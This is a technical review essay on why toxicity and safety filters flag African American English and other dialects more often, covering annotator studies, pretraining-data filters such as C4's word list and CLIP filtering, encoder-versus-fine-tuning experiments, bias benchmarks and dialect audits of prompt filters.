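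There is only weak evidence that the problem comes from white or prejudiced annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were in AAE and contained no vulgar words. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these five, and none of the beliefs in the questionnaire had a significant association with the offensiveness ratings. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs did rate the posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the AAE posts could be vulgar. Conservative and traditionalist raters found these AAE posts somewhat more offensive than other raters did.

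Racist beliefs correlated much more strongly with offensiveness ratings for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people (−0.51 in the first study). A pool with many annotators who hold those beliefs would therefore mainly produce false negatives on abuse of Black users. Recruiting more Black annotators might not do much to reduce false positives on AAE.

### Dialect or profanity?

All of the dialect figures so far depend on the Blodgett model, which infers dialect from the words in a tweet. If profanity is more common in the tweets it learned to classify as AAE, its AAE scores may partly measure profanity. The scores would then correlate with the label "offensive" even if dialect had no influence on the annotators.

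Davidson and colleagues addressed this by comparing only tweets that contain a particular word. One such word was the reclaimed form of a racial slur, spelled with a final "a", which appeared in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the others'. They report that disparities mostly persist in these comparisons but are usually smaller. The disparities persist partly because they count each harmful class separately. When the two harmful classes are added together, the classifier trained on the Davidson collection flagged about 99% of the tweets containing the word in both groups, so the rest of the tweet almost always affected only which harmful label it received.

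Even so, a few words can't explain the whole disparity. Across all tweets, with the two classes combined, the same classifier flagged 22.2% of the AAE users' tweets and 8.4% of the others', a gap of 13.8 points. The two words that Davidson and colleagues tested, the reclaimed slur and a common sexist insult, are too infrequent to account for more than 3.3 of those points. Sap and colleagues recalculated their correlations after removing the tweets that contained each word in turn, and almost all of the correlations remained. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta collection, where removing tweets with the reclaimed slur reduced the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. Neither check rules out the combined effect of many profane words.

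Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which is a better check because it doesn't rely on the Blodgett model. The classifier trained on the Davidson collection gave African American authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. On another set of tweets, grouped by estimated dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The disparity is therefore real, but about a third as large when measured by stated race. Some of the shrinkage is expected because many African Americans don't write most of their tweets in AAE, and some probably comes from the Blodgett model's sensitivity to profanity.

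It isn't clear that profanity and dialect can be separated. In 2018, Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. A filter that reacts to that one word still penalises people for their dialect. The distinction does matter for finding the cause, because a head can learn to penalise a particular word from labels alone, without inheriting that bias from the encoder.

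### Which text encoders learn from

An encoder never sees toxicity labels during ordinary pretraining, but filters often determine which text it sees. C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its language model T5. Its builders deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated the collection with and without this filter and found that it removed 42% of the pages that the Blodgett model classed as AAE and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

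Much of what the list removed was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in deleted pages. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

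AAE is rare in pretraining text mainly for reasons other than the list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated that AAE makes up 0.11% of C4's pages before the list is applied and 0.07% afterwards. Across 12 large collections, their estimates range from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. Their estimate for FineWeb-Edu, a baseline that keeps only educational pages, is 0.0009%. The filters matter, but the sources of the text probably matter more, since everyday speech in AAE is rarely written down on the web.

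Even these figures are uncertain, because the Blodgett model performs much worse on web pages than on tweets. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAE judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the model had selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. More than half of the texts the model selects from C4 are apparently not AAE, but it may also miss real AAE, so the true share could be higher or lower than the estimates.

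This weakens another of their findings, that 13 of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality gave AAE pages from RedPajama-v2 lower scores than white-aligned pages. They chose pages with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where the native speakers had found the dialect least often in C4, so the filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names as well as AAE. In a second test, on texts whose origin they knew, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations in AAE higher than both song lyrics and tweets. The filters' scores therefore depend on genre at least as clearly as on dialect.

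The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. An encoder could learn an inaccurate representation of AAE from such text, but nobody has yet shown that this happens in a way that affects a filter.

The C4 list also isn't responsible for the biases of every encoder. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, not on text filtered with that list, so the list can't explain what BERT associates with AAE. RoBERTa, its 2019 successor, was trained on the same sources plus news, stories and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Of these sources, Deas and colleagues audited only OpenWebText, where they put the share of AAE at 0.03%.

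### Which images encoders learn from

In image collections, the filter is often itself an encoder. The builders of LAION-5B and of DataComp, a similar collection, used CLIP to discard pairs of images and captions whose embeddings were not similar enough. This step was meant to remove mismatched pairs, not harmful content. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated it on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity.

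Pairs whose captions include words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than pairs with other identity terms. Captions in English passed 48% of the time, which is not surprising because CLIP learned from English captions. To study gender, Hong and colleagues used about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face analysis software found exactly one face. Images that the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more of an already under-represented group.

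The pattern varies by group. Among people under 20, images labelled female passed more often than images labelled male, while images of older women passed less often than images of older men. Hong and colleagues also used CLIP's embeddings to group faces by race, and found that the Asian group passed least often, followed by the white, Latino and Black groups. This result describes faces that CLIP places near a reference group, which may not match how the people would describe themselves.

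These are differences in outcomes, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Websites differ in how well they caption images. If sites with many pictures of older women write poor captions, even a fair filter would discard more of those pictures. A test to separate the two explanations would need to change only the person in the picture and keep the same caption.

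### The filtering loop

Together, these findings suggest a loop. Annotators judge a group's harmless content too harshly, and a filter learns from their labels. Developers use the filter to clean the data for a new encoder, which then trains on less of the group's ordinary content. Someone builds the next filter on that encoder, and the loop continues.

Parts of this loop exist. Developers have trained new versions of CLIP on collections that the original CLIP selected. *Apertus* (2025) describes a toxicity filter that feeds embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, into a small trained head for each language. Its developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language before training a new language model. Using a separate cutoff for each language stops the filter from removing far more of one language than another, but it doesn't protect dialects within a language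 in the same way.

Other developers still filter for toxicity or profanity. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes a toxicity filter among its standard steps, and *From Data to Device* (2026) describes removing profane German text with rules and word lists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such filters often exclude whole communities and topics. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits these filters together with guard models.

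The evidence for the individual links varies a good deal.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Annotators judge AAE more harshly when they lack context | Measured in an experiment, though the instructions also steered the annotators |
| Classifiers trained on existing labels flag AAE more often | Measured, including in classifiers with no pretraining |
| Filters remove more of some groups' content from pretraining data | Measured for C4's word list and for CLIP on DataComp; for 16 other text filters, researchers compared only scores |
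| An encoder trained on the filtered data places the group's harmless content closer to harmful content | Inferred |
| A safety classifier built on that encoder makes more unequal errors | Inferred |

A comparison by Dodge and colleagues comes closest to being evidence for the fourth link. They gave a question-answering model built on T5 a choice between pairs of ethnicities, and it associated "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model and C4 are biased in the same direction, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that one bias caused the other. The comparison also covers only the tone of the text that remained in C4, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing text.

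The loop also would not necessarily get worse with each turn. C4's word list kept 58% of AAE text and 94% of white-aligned English, which reduced the amount of AAE relative to white-aligned English by about 38%. If developers apply the same list to a fresh crawl of the web, the reduction is 38% again, because the crawl starts again from unfiltered text. The loss grows only if each new filter removes AAE more disproportionately than the one before, or if the web fills up with text from models trained on filtered data.

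Filtering could make an encoder less biased. The native speakers who read C4 for Deas and colleagues found more stereotyped and inappropriate texts in the version that hadn't been filtered with the word list, although they agreed poorly with one another on both judgements. Removing a page of insults about a group could weaken the encoder's association between that group and abuse, while removing a page by members of the group could strengthen it. A word list removes both kinds of page, and we can't tell from the audits of what it removed which effect is larger.

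## Experiments that change the encoder and measure the classifier

Steed and colleagues tested the encoder's contribution by changing it while keeping the labelled examples the same. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a set of Wikipedia comments, then fine-tuned damaged and untrained versions of it in the same way. Dixon and colleagues had found that "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in that set.

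### Damaging the encoder

The researchers describe their measure of disparity for each of 50 identity terms as a ratio of false positive rates, with comments in general as the baseline. Their printed formula instead uses the share of toxic comments that the classifier fails to flag, which makes it a ratio of false negative rates. The formula is probably a mistake, because in their results the terms that appear more often in toxic comments have higher ratios. A classifier that learns to associate a term with toxicity will flag more harmless comments containing it, which raises the ratio of false positive rates. It will also miss fewer toxic comments containing the term, which would lower a ratio of false negative rates.

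Bias in the encoder itself was measured with fill-in-the-gap sentences about, for example, a gay friend or a Muslim parent. RoBERTa predicted words for the gap, and a separate sentiment classifier rated how negative the 20 most likely words were. The average rating is the encoder's bias score for the identity term in the sentence.

They then changed the encoder in several ways. In one version they replaced all of RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which removes everything it learned in pretraining. In two others they added random noise to the word vectors at its input and left the later layers unchanged. The table compares each version with ordinary RoBERTa, with correlations calculated across the 50 terms.

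| Version of RoBERTa | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Correlation with the original encoder's bias scores | Correlation with the original classifier's disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Not pretrained | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The changes altered the encoder's bias scores much more than the classifier's disparities. Even the version with no pretraining treated the terms in a similar way, with a correlation of 0.64. It could only have learned that pattern from the labelled comments.

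However, the untrained version is a poor classifier. About 9.6% of the comments in this dataset are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time, well above the untrained version's average accuracy of 67.4%. If every training run performed like the average, the untrained version would wrongly flag at least a quarter of harmless comments, and no term could have a false positive rate more than about four times the overall rate. A few of the ten runs may instead have failed completely, since three runs that flagged everything and seven with 92% accuracy would give almost the same average. In either case, the untrained version's disparities are hard to compare with those of a classifier that works.

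The version with uniform noise is a better test, because its accuracy hardly fell. Its bias scores correlated at only 0.56 with the original ones, but its disparities correlated at 0.91 with the original disparities. This is good evidence that the classifier's disparities do not simply follow the sentiment the encoder associates with each term. Pretraining may still matter, because most of RoBERTa's pretrained weights were still in place.

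A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the disparities, so it would still have been 1 if every term's log ratio had halved. Steed and colleagues found that the median disparity fell modestly when they added noise or skipped pretraining, but the largest disparities, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink and may have grown. The fall in the median is hard to interpret for the versions with low accuracy, because ratios tend to shrink when a classifier flags more harmless comments of every kind.

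The remaining change was an attempt to debias the encoder with a method called SentDebias. It finds the directions in which embeddings differ when a sentence is about a woman instead of a man, and subtracts them:

ĥ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here h is the original embedding, the vⱼ are the directions, and γ sets how much to subtract. A value of 1 removes the directions exactly, and the researchers tried values as high as 50. They report results only for a different task, in which the classifier inferred people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The method reduced the encoder's bias score as intended, but the disparities at γ = 50 still correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's occupation when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Fine-tuning may have put back what the method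 removed, although Steed and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Jin and others in which the effect of a debiasing step did carry over to later tasks.

### Removing the terms from the training data

Steed and colleagues also made the opposite change. They deleted from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned an identity term, so the classifier never saw the term with a label. Keeping or deleting these comments, with or without pretraining, gives four cases. The figures are again correlations with the disparities of the ordinary classifier.

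| | Comments with the terms kept | Comments with the terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern of disparities persisted when the researchers removed either pretraining or the labelled comments, and disappeared only when they removed both. Each seems able to produce much of the pattern without the other. If so, an experiment that changes only one of them will make it look unimportant. The finding that changes to the encoder make little difference is therefore weaker evidence against the encoder's influence than it first appears.

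The cell with 0.93 is the best evidence in the study that encoders do contribute. The fine-tuned classifier called a text toxic when its only word was "gay". Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from web text that people often use the word as an insult, so the classifier could call it toxic without any labelled example.

The fine-tuning data also contributed to the bias. A classifier trained without the word "gay" is still trained on many other insults labelled "toxic", and its head learns to give weight to whatever those insults have in common. If RoBERTa places "gay" near them, the head will give it a higher toxicity score too. An untrained encoder has no such arrangement of words, so a term missing from the fine-tuning data gets no particular score. But a small number of fine-tuning comments mentioning "gay" was enough to give the untrained model the same bias as the pretrained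 one.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design on BERT, with 25 identity terms instead of 50 and five training runs instead of ten. Most of their results were the same. The disparities stayed roughly stable when they added uniform noise or skipped pretraining, and deleting comments with identity terms helped only when the model had not been pretrained. Their abstract suggests that small changes to the fine-tuning data have a large effect on a pretrained model, which contradicts this result. They also printed the same formula for false positive bias, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which error rate the code computes.

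Baksi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing indirect clues to gender. In the occupation task, the biographies no longer contained pronouns, and balancing the number of men and women in each occupation did not change the disparities. They then used BERT's embeddings to find the 75 words closest to "he" and "she", and deleted those too. The pretrained model's gender disparity fell in every occupation. Changing the fine-tuning data can therefore reduce a pretrained model's disparities if the change also affects words that indirectly indicate the group. Baksi and colleagues did not test this on toxicity, where such words would include insults that the classifier needs to recognise.

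### How much each source explains

Steed and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much the encoder and the fine-tuning data each contribute. They predicted the logarithm of a term's false positive ratio from two main variables, the encoder's negative sentiment towards the term and the proportion of the term's mentions in the fine-tuning data that are toxic. In their main result, an increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment (one standard deviation) was associated with 3.7% more false positives, and an increase of 10 percentage points in the toxic proportion with 6.3% more. They concluded that the fine-tuning data matter more.

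Those figures pool several versions of the encoder, and the results for individual versions differ from the pooled ones. A coefficient of 0.5 in the table means that an increase of 0.1 in the variable goes with about 5% more false positives.

| Versions of RoBERTa included | Coefficient for negative sentiment | Coefficient for toxic mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |
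| Noise added | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| Comments with identity terms deleted | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Not pretrained | 0.029 | 0.425 |

More than half of the pooled observations come from encoders with added noise, for which the sentiment score is a worse predictor. For unmodified RoBERTa, the version a builder would use, the two coefficients differ by only 0.059, which is less than the standard error of either. The untrained version's sentiment scores are meaningless and, as expected, predict nothing.

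Steed and colleagues also used the regression to test whether the link between encoder and classifier is a coincidence. Across the 50 terms, RoBERTa's sentiment scores correlated at 0.59 with the classifier's disparities. They argue that this is mostly because the pretraining text and the labelled comments share the same prejudices. If that were the whole explanation, the coefficient for sentiment should fall towards zero once the regression controls for toxic mentions. Something like this happened in the occupation task, where the coefficient went from 0.043 to −0.068. But in the toxicity task it barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568. When the encoder was scored instead by the probability it assigns to toxic sentences about each group, the coefficient fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer statistically significant.

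The claim that toxic mentions explain more of the variation between terms than sentiment does is better supported. For unmodified RoBERTa, sentiment alone accounted for about 7% of the variation, and adding toxic mentions raised this to 29%. None of these estimates is very precise. The researchers measured each term with seven sentence templates and entered each measurement as a separate observation, although a term has only one false positive rate. The 315 observations for unmodified RoBERTa therefore represent about 45 terms, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty.

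Together, the experiments count against the strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis, in which the encoder mostly determines the disparity, but support the weak form.

### Scoring an encoder for bias

Researchers can score an encoder by its sentiment towards identity terms, but they more often use three published tests, SEAT, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The examples here are invented and follow the format of each test.

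SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, compares embeddings of very plain sentences. An item might ask whether "This is a Muslim" lies closer to "This is dangerous" than to "This is pleasant", and whether the same is true of "This is a Christian". For each group sentence x, the tester computes the difference between its average cosine similarity to a set A of unpleasant sentences and to a set B of pleasant ones:

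s(x) = mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b)

The score is the difference between the two groups' averages of s, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the group sentences. A score of 0 means the encoder associates both groups equally with unpleasant things.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are terrible drivers" and "Men are terrible drivers". The tester hides the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and measures how well the encoder predicts them. The score is the share of pairs in which the encoder assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, so an encoder with no bias either way on this test would score 50%.

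StereoSet gives the encoder a sentence such as "Girls are usually ___" and three possible completions, which are a stereotyped word ("gentle"), a word that goes against the stereotype ("tough") and a meaningless one ("triangular"). The bias score is the share of items in which the encoder rates the stereotyped word as more likely than the word that goes against the stereotype, and 50% is again neutral. The meaningless option tests whether the encoder can distinguish words that make sense in the sentence from words that don't.

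These tests measure stereotypes in general. An encoder that associates women with bad driving does not necessarily represent harmless comments about women as similar to abusive ones, and only the second bias would directly cause false positives in a toxicity filter.

The tests also give conflicting results. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, applied all three to RoBERTa, BERT and ALBERT, a small 2019 variant of BERT. These are the scores for religion.

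| Encoder | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 59.0% | 60.3% | 0.430 |
| BERT | 71.4% | 59.7% | 0.491 |
| RoBERTa | 77.1% | 64.2% | 0.126 |

RoBERTa is the most biased of the three encoders according to CrowS-Pairs and the least biased according to SEAT, so a builder looking for the fairest encoder would choose differently depending on the test. The scores also aren't very stable. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis could not reproduce the values originally published for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and they attribute the difference to a newer version of the software library that runs the encoders.

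### Do the scores predict disparities?

Several studies have found no reliable link between a pretrained model's bias scores and unequal errors in the classifiers built on it. Steed and colleagues cite 2021 work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no reliable correlation for word2vec and other older word vectors similar to GloVe. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis describe two 2022 studies, by Cao and others and by Kaneko and others, that found no strong evidence of a link for language models.

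Elsafoury and Katsigiannis suspected that the test data was the problem. They used Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles in which human annotators had recorded which groups each comment was about. Among test comments about only one group, 27% of those about Black people were toxic, compared with 20% of those about white people and 7% of those about Asian people. A classifier's error rates could differ between these groups simply because the comments about them differ.

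They therefore built a balanced test set by copying each comment and swapping the group words, so that a comment about men also appeared as a comment about women, and one about Muslims also appeared with Christians and Jews. This turned about 21,000 comments into 55,476, with the same proportion of toxic comments for every group within a category. The copies kept the original labels, which won't always be right. For example, "white" often appears near "supremacists" in these comments, and swapping it gives a phrase with a rather different meaning.

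After fine-tuning the three encoders, they compared women with men, the average of Black and Asian people with white people, and the average of Jews and Muslims with Christians. They measured the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate (the share of toxic comments the classifier catches) and AUC. On the balanced test set, they reported a consistent positive correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and all three gaps. They found no consistent correlation on the original comments, which they suggest is why earlier studies missed the link.

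Their own figures are less consistent than this. For each encoder separately, the correlations with CrowS-Pairs scores were as follows.

| Encoder | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.466 | 0.999 | 0.233 |
| BERT | −0.536 | 0.819 | −0.369 |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.555 |

Two of BERT's three correlations are negative. The high values elsewhere are less convincing than they look, because each correlation uses only three points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. One of the nine does, but this is weak evidence because testing nine correlations makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

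The correlations also only show whether a given encoder has larger gaps in the categories where it is more stereotyped, while a builder wants to know whether a more stereotyped encoder makes a less fair classifier. The published scores allow a rough check of this. Each cell gives the CrowS-Pairs score followed by the gap in false positive rates.

| | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 54.1%, 0.6 points | 58.0%, 0.8 points | 60.6%, 0.4 points |
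| Race | 51.3%, 0.8 points | 58.1%, 1.5 points | 52.7%, 0.3 points |
| Religion | 59.0%, 0.9 points | 71.4%, 0.8 points | 77.1%, 2.1 points |

For race and religion, the encoder with the highest score has the largest gap, but for gender, the encoder with the highest score has the smallest gap. Three encoders are far too few to show whether the scores predict the gaps, and most of the gaps are very small.

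The gaps in true positive rates are much larger for religion, at 10.8 points for ALBERT, 6.2 for BERT and 16.0 for RoBERTa. Balancing the test set made these gaps bigger. RoBERTa's was 3.0 points on the original comments. Since the balanced set uses the same sentences for each religion, the larger gap means that RoBERTa's classifier catches the same abuse much more often when it names some religions than others. The published figures are absolute differences, so they don't show which religions get less protection.

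Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also compared the encoder with two kinds of imbalance between groups in the fine-tuning data, one in the proportion of toxic comments and the other in the number of comments. They conclude, as Steed and colleagues did, that the data matter more than the encoder, but the correlations supporting this conclusion use the same three categories. All three encoders were fine-tuned on the same data, so they have identical data scores, which rank religion first, race second and gender third. These scores therefore can't explain why one encoder has larger gaps than another. For RoBERTa's false positive and true positive gaps, the encoder's scores gave higher correlations than the data scores did.

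### Trials of debiasing

The same researchers then tried to reduce the gaps, which is a stronger test because it is an intervention. They applied SentDebias before fine-tuning and, separately, after it. They also changed the training data by adding slightly reworded copies of toxic comments until toxic and harmless comments were about equally common for every group, and by swapping group words as in the test set, so that each group appeared in the same sentences. The table shows in how many of the nine combinations of encoder and category the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate and AUC all shrank.

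| Change | AUC | Cases in which all three gaps shrank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830–0.851 | – |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 0.829–0.856 | 1 of 9 |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 0.421–0.561 | 5 of 9 |
| More toxic comments | 0.816–0.842 | 2 of 9 |
| Swapped group words | 0.837–0.873 | 6 of 9 |
| Swapped words and more toxic comments | 0.803–0.825 | 5 of 9 |
| Both of these and SentDebias before fine-tuning | 0.791–0.842 | 5 of 9 |

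Debiasing the encoder before fine-tuning helped very little. All three gaps shrank only for RoBERTa and religion, where the true positive gap fell from 16.0 to 10.0 points. For BERT and religion, all three grew. Combining the method with the two changes in the data improved the same five cases as the data changes alone.

One reason may be that SentDebias did not make the encoders neutral. A neutral encoder scores 50% on CrowS-Pairs, but Elsafoury and Katsigiannis treat a lower score as less bias. When they removed racial bias from BERT, its score for race fell from 58.1% to 39.8%, which is further from neutral than before, in the opposite direction. The same happened with race in ALBERT and RoBERTa. The SEAT scores were the same to three decimal places before and after. These results make it hard to tell what the method's failure shows about encoders.

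Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning narrowed the gap in error rates between groups only because it made the classifiers useless. Their AUC was near 0.5, which is no better than chance, and most of them flagged almost everything or almost nothing. A filter that flags nothing has equal error rates for any two groups, so a small gap means little without a measure of accuracy.

Swapping the group words was the most successful change and slightly improved the AUC of all three classifiers. It reduced RoBERTa's true positive gap for religion from 16.0 points to 0.3, but increased RoBERTa's false positive gap for race from 0.3 points to 1.8. The test favours this method because the researchers made the training and test sets with the same kind of swap. A classifier that learns to treat "Muslim" and "Christian" alike in otherwise identical sentences will do well on such a test. It may do less well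 with real comments, in which people reveal a religion or ethnicity through names, places and ways of writing.

They also measured how much a classifier's score changed when only the word naming the group was changed. For BERT, swapping the racial group changed the average score by 0.030 before the treatment and 0.003 after it. This measure averages the changes before taking the absolute value, so large increases and decreases can cancel out, and the true sensitivity may be higher.

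### The same encoder with different results

If the encoder mostly determined the disparity, two classifiers built on the same encoder from the same labelled data should have similar disparities. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested this while comparing 14 pretrained models, from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to DeBERTa-large (400 million). They fine-tuned each model on Jigsaw, a dataset of English comments on news articles, and on HateXplain, a much smaller dataset of English posts from Twitter and Gab.

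The study compared the classifier's results on comments that mention religion with its results on comments that don't, and did the same for race and gender. Its measure, equalised odds, is the larger of two gaps between the groups: the gap in true positive rate and the gap in false positive rate. A classifier with a false positive gap of 4 percentage points and a true positive gap of 11 would score 0.11.

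The 14 models differed little in accuracy but considerably in fairness, where the best and worst were about 0.10 apart on Jigsaw and 0.15 apart on HateXplain. Taken alone, this suggests that the choice of encoder matters a good deal.

But Baldini and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the head and the order of the training examples, but does not change the pretrained encoder or the labels. On Jigsaw, the seed alone changed equalised odds by up to 0.05. On HateXplain, it changed equalised odds for religion by 0.15 or more in several models. The large version of DeBERTa scored between 0.11 and 0.30, which made it one of the best or one of the worst models in the comparison, depending on the seed. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

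On the smaller dataset, the seed made as much difference as the choice of encoder. Neither the encoder nor the labels can explain the variation between seeds. One explanation is that many combinations of weights fit the training data about equally well but differ in how they treat groups, as in Khani and Liang's small linear model. A builder can therefore train several versions, measure the disparity of each and keep the one with the smallest, without changing the encoder.

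The result is also a reason to be cautious when comparing encoders. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis reported false positive gaps of 0.3 to 2.1 points, with one figure for each encoder and category. The two studies measured different things, but if changing the seed can shift equalised odds by 5 points on similar news comments, a 1-point difference between BERT and RoBERTa could easily be chance.

Model size explained little of the variation in fairness. Across the seeds and models, the correlation between size and equalised odds was −0.357 on Jigsaw and −0.188 on HateXplain, so larger models were slightly fairer if anything. Some researchers had argued that larger models would be more biased because they absorb more from uncurated text. We can't conclude much about what makes an encoder fair, because the 14 models also differ in architecture, training method and pretraining text.

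The amount of fine-tuning data mattered more on Jigsaw. Disparities generally kept shrinking with more labelled comments, even after accuracy had stopped improving, so a builder who stops collecting labels when accuracy levels off may stop too early. The pattern didn't appear on HateXplain, perhaps because that dataset is too small for stable results.

Baldini and colleagues also reduced disparities without retraining anything. They adjusted the finished classifiers' scores with the Fair Score Transformer, which changes the scores as little as it can while bringing the groups' error rates closer together. For BERT on Jigsaw, this lowered equalised odds for religion from 0.18 to 0.08. The measure also fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for comments that mention Muslims and from 0.10 to 0.03 for those that mention Christians, but it stayed at 0.06 for those that mention Jews. For race it fell only from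 0.10 to 0.09. The adjustment works whether the encoder, the labels or the seed caused the disparity, so its success doesn't help to identify the cause.

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis point out a drawback of comparing comments that mention religion with comments that don't. The comparison measures how a classifier reacts to a sensitive topic, but a classifier could treat all religions equally badly and score poorly, or treat two religions very differently and score well. BERT's results for individual religions range from 0.06 to 0.20, a spread that the broad category can hide.

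### From fine-tuned to frozen encoders

All of these experiments used fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 labelled comments, which could easily have overwritten what the encoder learned in pretraining. The models were also released between 2018 and 2021, and current guard models are many times larger.

Labels have less influence on the image filters that keep CLIP frozen, and none on Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which has no trained head. The encoder therefore probably accounts for more of the disparity in these filters than in the text classifiers that Steed and colleagues tested.

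## Audits of text classifiers across dialects

Most of the experiments on identity terms changed or removed single words, but a dialect can change the spelling, grammar and vocabulary of a whole text without changing its meaning. To test how dialect affects a classifier, auditors can rewrite the same text in several dialects, which keeps the meaning fixed, or collect text that people wrote themselves, which guarantees that the language is real.

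### The same prompts in six varieties of English

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts from standard American English (SAE) into AAE, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, which gave 23,080 rewritten prompts. Of the original prompts, 2,216 were harmful and came from an existing benchmark, and 2,400 were harmless and based on captions of ordinary photographs of food, animals, landscapes and so on. Each rewritten prompt describes the same picture as its SAE original, so a difference in flag rates can't arise because one group asks for more harmful pictures. The older Twitter audits couldn't exclude that possibility.

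They ran all the prompts through three filters. The first was the DistilBERT filter trained on Reddit posts. The second, LatentGuard, compares a prompt's embedding with the embeddings of a list of harmful concepts and flags the prompt if any similarity is high enough. The third was OpenAI's moderation service, whose workings are not public.

| Variety | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | DistilBERT: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
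|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

The DistilBERT filter's false positive rate rose from 15.58% in Standard American English (SAE) to 32.37% in African American English and 43.75in Chicano English, but it stayed flat for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English. A harmless prompt describing a passenger train at a station scored 0.15 in SAE but 0.93 in a Chicano English version that included the phrase "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff".

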